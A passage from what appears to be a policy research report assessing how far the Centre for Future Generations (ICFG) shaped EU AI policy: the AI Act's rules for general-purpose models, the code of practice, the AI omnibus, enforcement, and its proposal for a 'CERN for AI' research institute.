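| January 2025 | | Second report, *Building CERN for AI* |
| July 2025 | Final code | |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI | No position found |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | |

### The AI Act

When ICFG arrived in Brussels, negotiators were still divided over foundation models, then the term for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on such models, described their positions on 1 December. The Parliament wanted binding requirements. The Commission and Spain, which held the Council presidency, favoured a two-tier system. France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with few requirements.

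ICFG opposed the French, German and Italian plan in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* (Centre for Future Generations). The article is undated, but it mentions the rehiring of OpenAI's leaders in November 2023 and describes the talks as ongoing. Hacker's *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) dates the deal to 8 December, so ICFG probably published the article in the last two weeks or so of negotiation.

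ICFG asked negotiators to keep Article 28b, the draft provision on foundation models, under which it said larger models would face more scrutiny. It gave several reasons:

- Without the article, a few large developers would regulate themselves while smaller businesses that build on their models carried the legal duties.
- A flaw in a model can affect every application built on it, so checking only the applications is like inspecting rooms and ignoring the building's design.
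- Rules for the model's developer make compliance simpler for the small firms that use it.
- The leadership crisis at OpenAI had exposed how fragile a developer's own governance can be.

The French developer Mistral AI made the main counterargument, complaining about the burden of compliance. ICFG replied that European developers were already struggling against American ones, and that lighter rules for some companies could distort competition further. This answers only part of the complaint, because the exemption would have covered Mistral too.

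The final Act contains what ICFG wanted, although the article number and wording changed. All providers of general-purpose models have binding duties, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most capable models) have additional duties.

ICFG may have had little to do with this, since the Parliament, the Commission and Spain already wanted binding rules and other groups were making the same case. On 29 November 2023, researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations endorsed the Spanish approach in a letter, according to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), a page on an independent AI Act website. It is unclear whether ICFG signed the letter.

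### The code of practice

ICFG's annual report for 2025, the year the code was finished, describes the organisation's AI work without mentioning the code. The one reference found elsewhere is in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that the proposed institute adopt a safety framework of the kind the draft code required.

ICFG may still have made a submission. The Centre for Future Generations notes in its website profile that ICFG has a "Policy input" page for its consultation replies, and the Commission runs a public feedback portal. The web searches behind this finding covered neither, so both are worth checking.

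Even ICFG's publications may not show everything it asked for. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited working group participants and plenary observers to comment through a survey by 30 March 2025. ICFG could have responded without publishing its answers.

ICFG's closest published work is on risk thresholds, the limits beyond which a danger becomes unacceptable. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. They found that AI developers mostly governed themselves, whereas in the other industries governments commonly define acceptable risk, companies have to prove that they meet the standard, and outside inspectors check. US nuclear operators, for example, must keep the risk of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

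ICFG turned this into four requests to governments before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, in Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*. It wanted them to:

- agree that AI needs international, standardised risk thresholds
- set interim thresholds in words rather than numbers, and improve them over time
- standardise AI terminology
- create national regulators to apply international safety standards.

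The final code only partly matches ICFG's requests. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define levels of risk and explain which they accept, but they choose those levels themselves. ICFG had pointed to industries where governments make that choice as examples to follow. It also addressed its requests to a summit, not to the code's drafters, so the overlap is weak evidence that ICFG influenced the code.

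ICFG may have left the code to others on purpose. It says in its annual report that much of Brussels is "rightly focused" on implementing laws such as the AI Act, and that policymakers also need analysis of what comes next.

### The AI omnibus

The Commission justified the AI omnibus, formally the Digital Omnibus on AI, by saying that implementation was slow in member states and companies needed more time, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The omnibus is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

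The independent AI Act website lists the main changes. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in schools, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The omnibus also adds two prohibited practices, softens the duty to train staff in AI, and gives direct enforcement powers to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

Other groups lobbied openly on the proposal. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted a higher computing threshold for models with systemic risk. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that the changes make the Act harder to enforce and do not simplify it. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, forty organisations asked lawmakers to reject the proposal.

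ICFG did not sign that letter, but this is weak evidence of its view because the letter is mainly about fundamental rights, not frontier AI. The computing threshold is closer to its concerns, since raising it would take some models out of the stricter tier that ICFG supported in 2023. The submission that the Centre for Future Generations (2025) made to Ireland's consultation on its Council presidency, a few weeks after the Commission's proposal, may contain a position.

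### Enforcement and ICFG's tracker

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. It is unclear whether ICFG joined the appeal.

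ICFG's work on enforcement began in 2025 with its Enforcement Initiative, which includes an Enforcement Tracker. The tracker follows how the EU applies the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Digital Markets Act for the largest technology companies. ICFG describes it as an evidence base that shows "where the rules bite and where gaps remain".

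Searches turned up no findings from the tracker on the AI Act. It could not have recorded any Commission penalties against model developers in 2025, because the Commission had no power to impose them that year. The tracker is also not a request for a particular law.

### What a "CERN for AI" would be

ICFG made the case for the institute in *CERN for AI*, a report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. The report dates from 4 September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. On the report's web page, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues asked the incoming Commissioners to draw up an action plan "swiftly". *Building CERN for AI* followed in January 2025 with a detailed design.

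The institute would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, turn promising methods into large systems, and develop applications and hardware. In-house teams would do some of the work. For the rest, programme directors would have wide freedom to choose and fund outside researchers, as they do at ARPA, the US defence research agency that created the internet's precursor.

At least a quarter of the institute's computing and staff budget would go to foundational research, such as working out how models reach their answers. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that the money would otherwise gradually shift to projects with quick results.

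The other main features are:

- **Legal basis:** a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between the public and private sectors, under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.
- **Governance:** a board of political representatives from member countries would decide strategy, with votes partly weighted by investment. Two independent expert boards would advise it, and an executive director would run daily operations.
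- **Membership:** EU and European Economic Area countries, plus trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at a lower tier without voting rights or access to the most sensitive work.
- **Cost:** €30–35 billion over the first three years, of which about €25 billion would pay for data centres. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of it.

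The legal recommendation comes from a comparison of six existing institutions, which ICFG commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit. One attraction is speed, as EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

EuroHPC is a less encouraging precedent for recruitment. Petropoulos and colleagues cite EU auditors who found that it had hired only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. They blame its unclear governance and self-imposed hiring restrictions, and say the new institute should avoid both.

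Under the treaty, the Council would set up a Joint Undertaking on a proposal from the Commission, after consulting the Parliament. National governments would therefore be an important target for anyone lobbying for the institute.

The institute would build AI and set safety standards only for itself, whereas the AI Act imposes duties on companies and penalties for breaking them. ICFG hopes that other developers would follow the institute's example. It also argues that Europe will struggle to oversee an industry based mostly elsewhere, so the institute would complement the Act rather than replace it.

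### Would it be one more laboratory?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contains the most serious objection found. Its author expects an institute promoted as a source of sovereignty or trustworthy AI to end up as another laboratory building models. Unless all developers paused, it would stay two or three generations behind the leaders. The author would prefer an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. (ICFG's own work on risk thresholds also presents the nuclear inspection system as a good example.)

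ICFG's figures lend the objection some support. Its plan includes about €25 billion for data centres over three years, but Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

They reply that the biggest budget does not guarantee success. Their example is DeepSeek, a "relatively poorly-resourced" Chinese company that did well with newer training methods. But ICFG weakened this argument a few months later in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI in science*, saying that DeepSeek's efficiency gains had still required "billion-dollar infrastructure investments comparable to Western labs".

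ICFG gives a better answer elsewhere in the blueprint, where it says the institute would not need to lead from its first day and should choose problems that companies and universities are unlikely to tackle. Research on reliability could be valuable even if the institute's own models were behind. However, the plan reserves only a quarter of the budget for foundational research, so the institute could still easily become the laboratory the critic describes.

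In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel concede that the institute's cost is "significant" but warn that Europe could otherwise miss the next technology boom. The blueprint compares the cost with an estimate from the Parliament's research service that Europe needs €34–114 billion of public funding a year to compete in advanced digital technology. At €10–12 billion a year, the institute would cost about a tenth to a third of that.

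### The request to the Commission

The response on AI in science is the clearest formal request to the EU on AI that turned up. In 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on a planned body called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. ICFG wanted RAISE to become the research arm of a CERN for AI, with:

- a central hub where leading researchers work together, as well as a network of outside programmes
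- legal independence from the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, so that it could pay competitive salaries
- first call on the public share of computing power in the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres
- its own European general-purpose models.

ICFG argued that European research is too scattered, that companies will not adopt AI they cannot trust, and that Europe has concentrated too much on specialised systems. It also claimed that the AI industry spends about 2% of its research budget on safety, compared with 50–90% in other industries. This comparison comes from an earlier ICFG report, so it is not independent evidence for the claim.

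The Commission seems to have met the request only in part. Its October 2025 strategy for AI in science described RAISE as a virtual institute that would pool resources across Europe. That resembles the network ICFG wanted, but not the central hub. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, says the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed and calls for a pan-European research centre.

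Future lobbying for the institute may appear under another organisation's name. ICFG said in its policy plan, approved in November 2025, that its AI work would "revolve around" a CERN for AI. Its AI team has since left for Arq, and ICFG now describes its AI programme as helping policymakers decide how much autonomy AI systems should have.

### Scenarios for the next decade

In June 2025, ICFG published *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, a set of five interactive scenarios for how general-purpose AI could develop over the next decade and affect jobs, international politics and society. Governments can use them to test whether a policy would still work if AI developed faster or differently than expected.

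According to a press release reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *'Business-as-Usual' AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis*, ICFG accompanied its scenarios with requests for more technical expertise in government, more agile policymaking and better foresight. These requests are broad, and none is an amendment to the AI Act or the code, so they can't be compared with a clause in either text.

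### Did ICFG put the idea on the EU agenda?

ICFG says in its policy plan that its work in 2025 "helped get" the CERN for AI idea onto the EU's policy agenda. In its annual report, it says that the January 2025 blueprint helped move the idea "to the top" of that agenda.

The first version doesn't fit the dates. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI research council modelled on CERN in July 2024, before ICFG published either report. ICFG acknowledges in the annual report that it wrote both reports after she raised the idea.

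By September 2024, von der Leyen had also tasked new Commissioners with pursuing it, as Reddel and Pataki noted at the time in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. They acknowledged earlier proposals but considered them too narrowly focused on science and academia.

The second version is harder to test. ICFG had access to decision-makers. The blueprint lists the MEP Eva Maydell among those who gave input or feedback, and refers to many conversations with EU institutions and national governments after the first report. It also drew coverage in several countries, including a full feature in a leading Italian business newspaper. ICFG may well have helped to keep the idea under discussion and given officials a more detailed version of it.

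But the Commission took the idea in a different direction. In February 2025, a month after the blueprint, it compared its plan for AI gigafactories to a CERN for AI. The gigafactories are shared computing facilities, whereas ICFG was asking for a research institute with its own staff and mission.

Research for this report found no Commission document that cites the blueprint, no official who credits it, and no later EU proposal that contains a distinctive feature of ICFG's design. Any of these would be better evidence of influence.

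ICFG says the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report referred to some of the thinking on AI and jobs in its scenarios, a claim that is easier to check. The Centre for Future Generations also sent feedback to the Commission's call for evidence for that report, which opened on 19 February 2025. A citation in the report would confirm that officials had read the work, but not that it had changed a policy.
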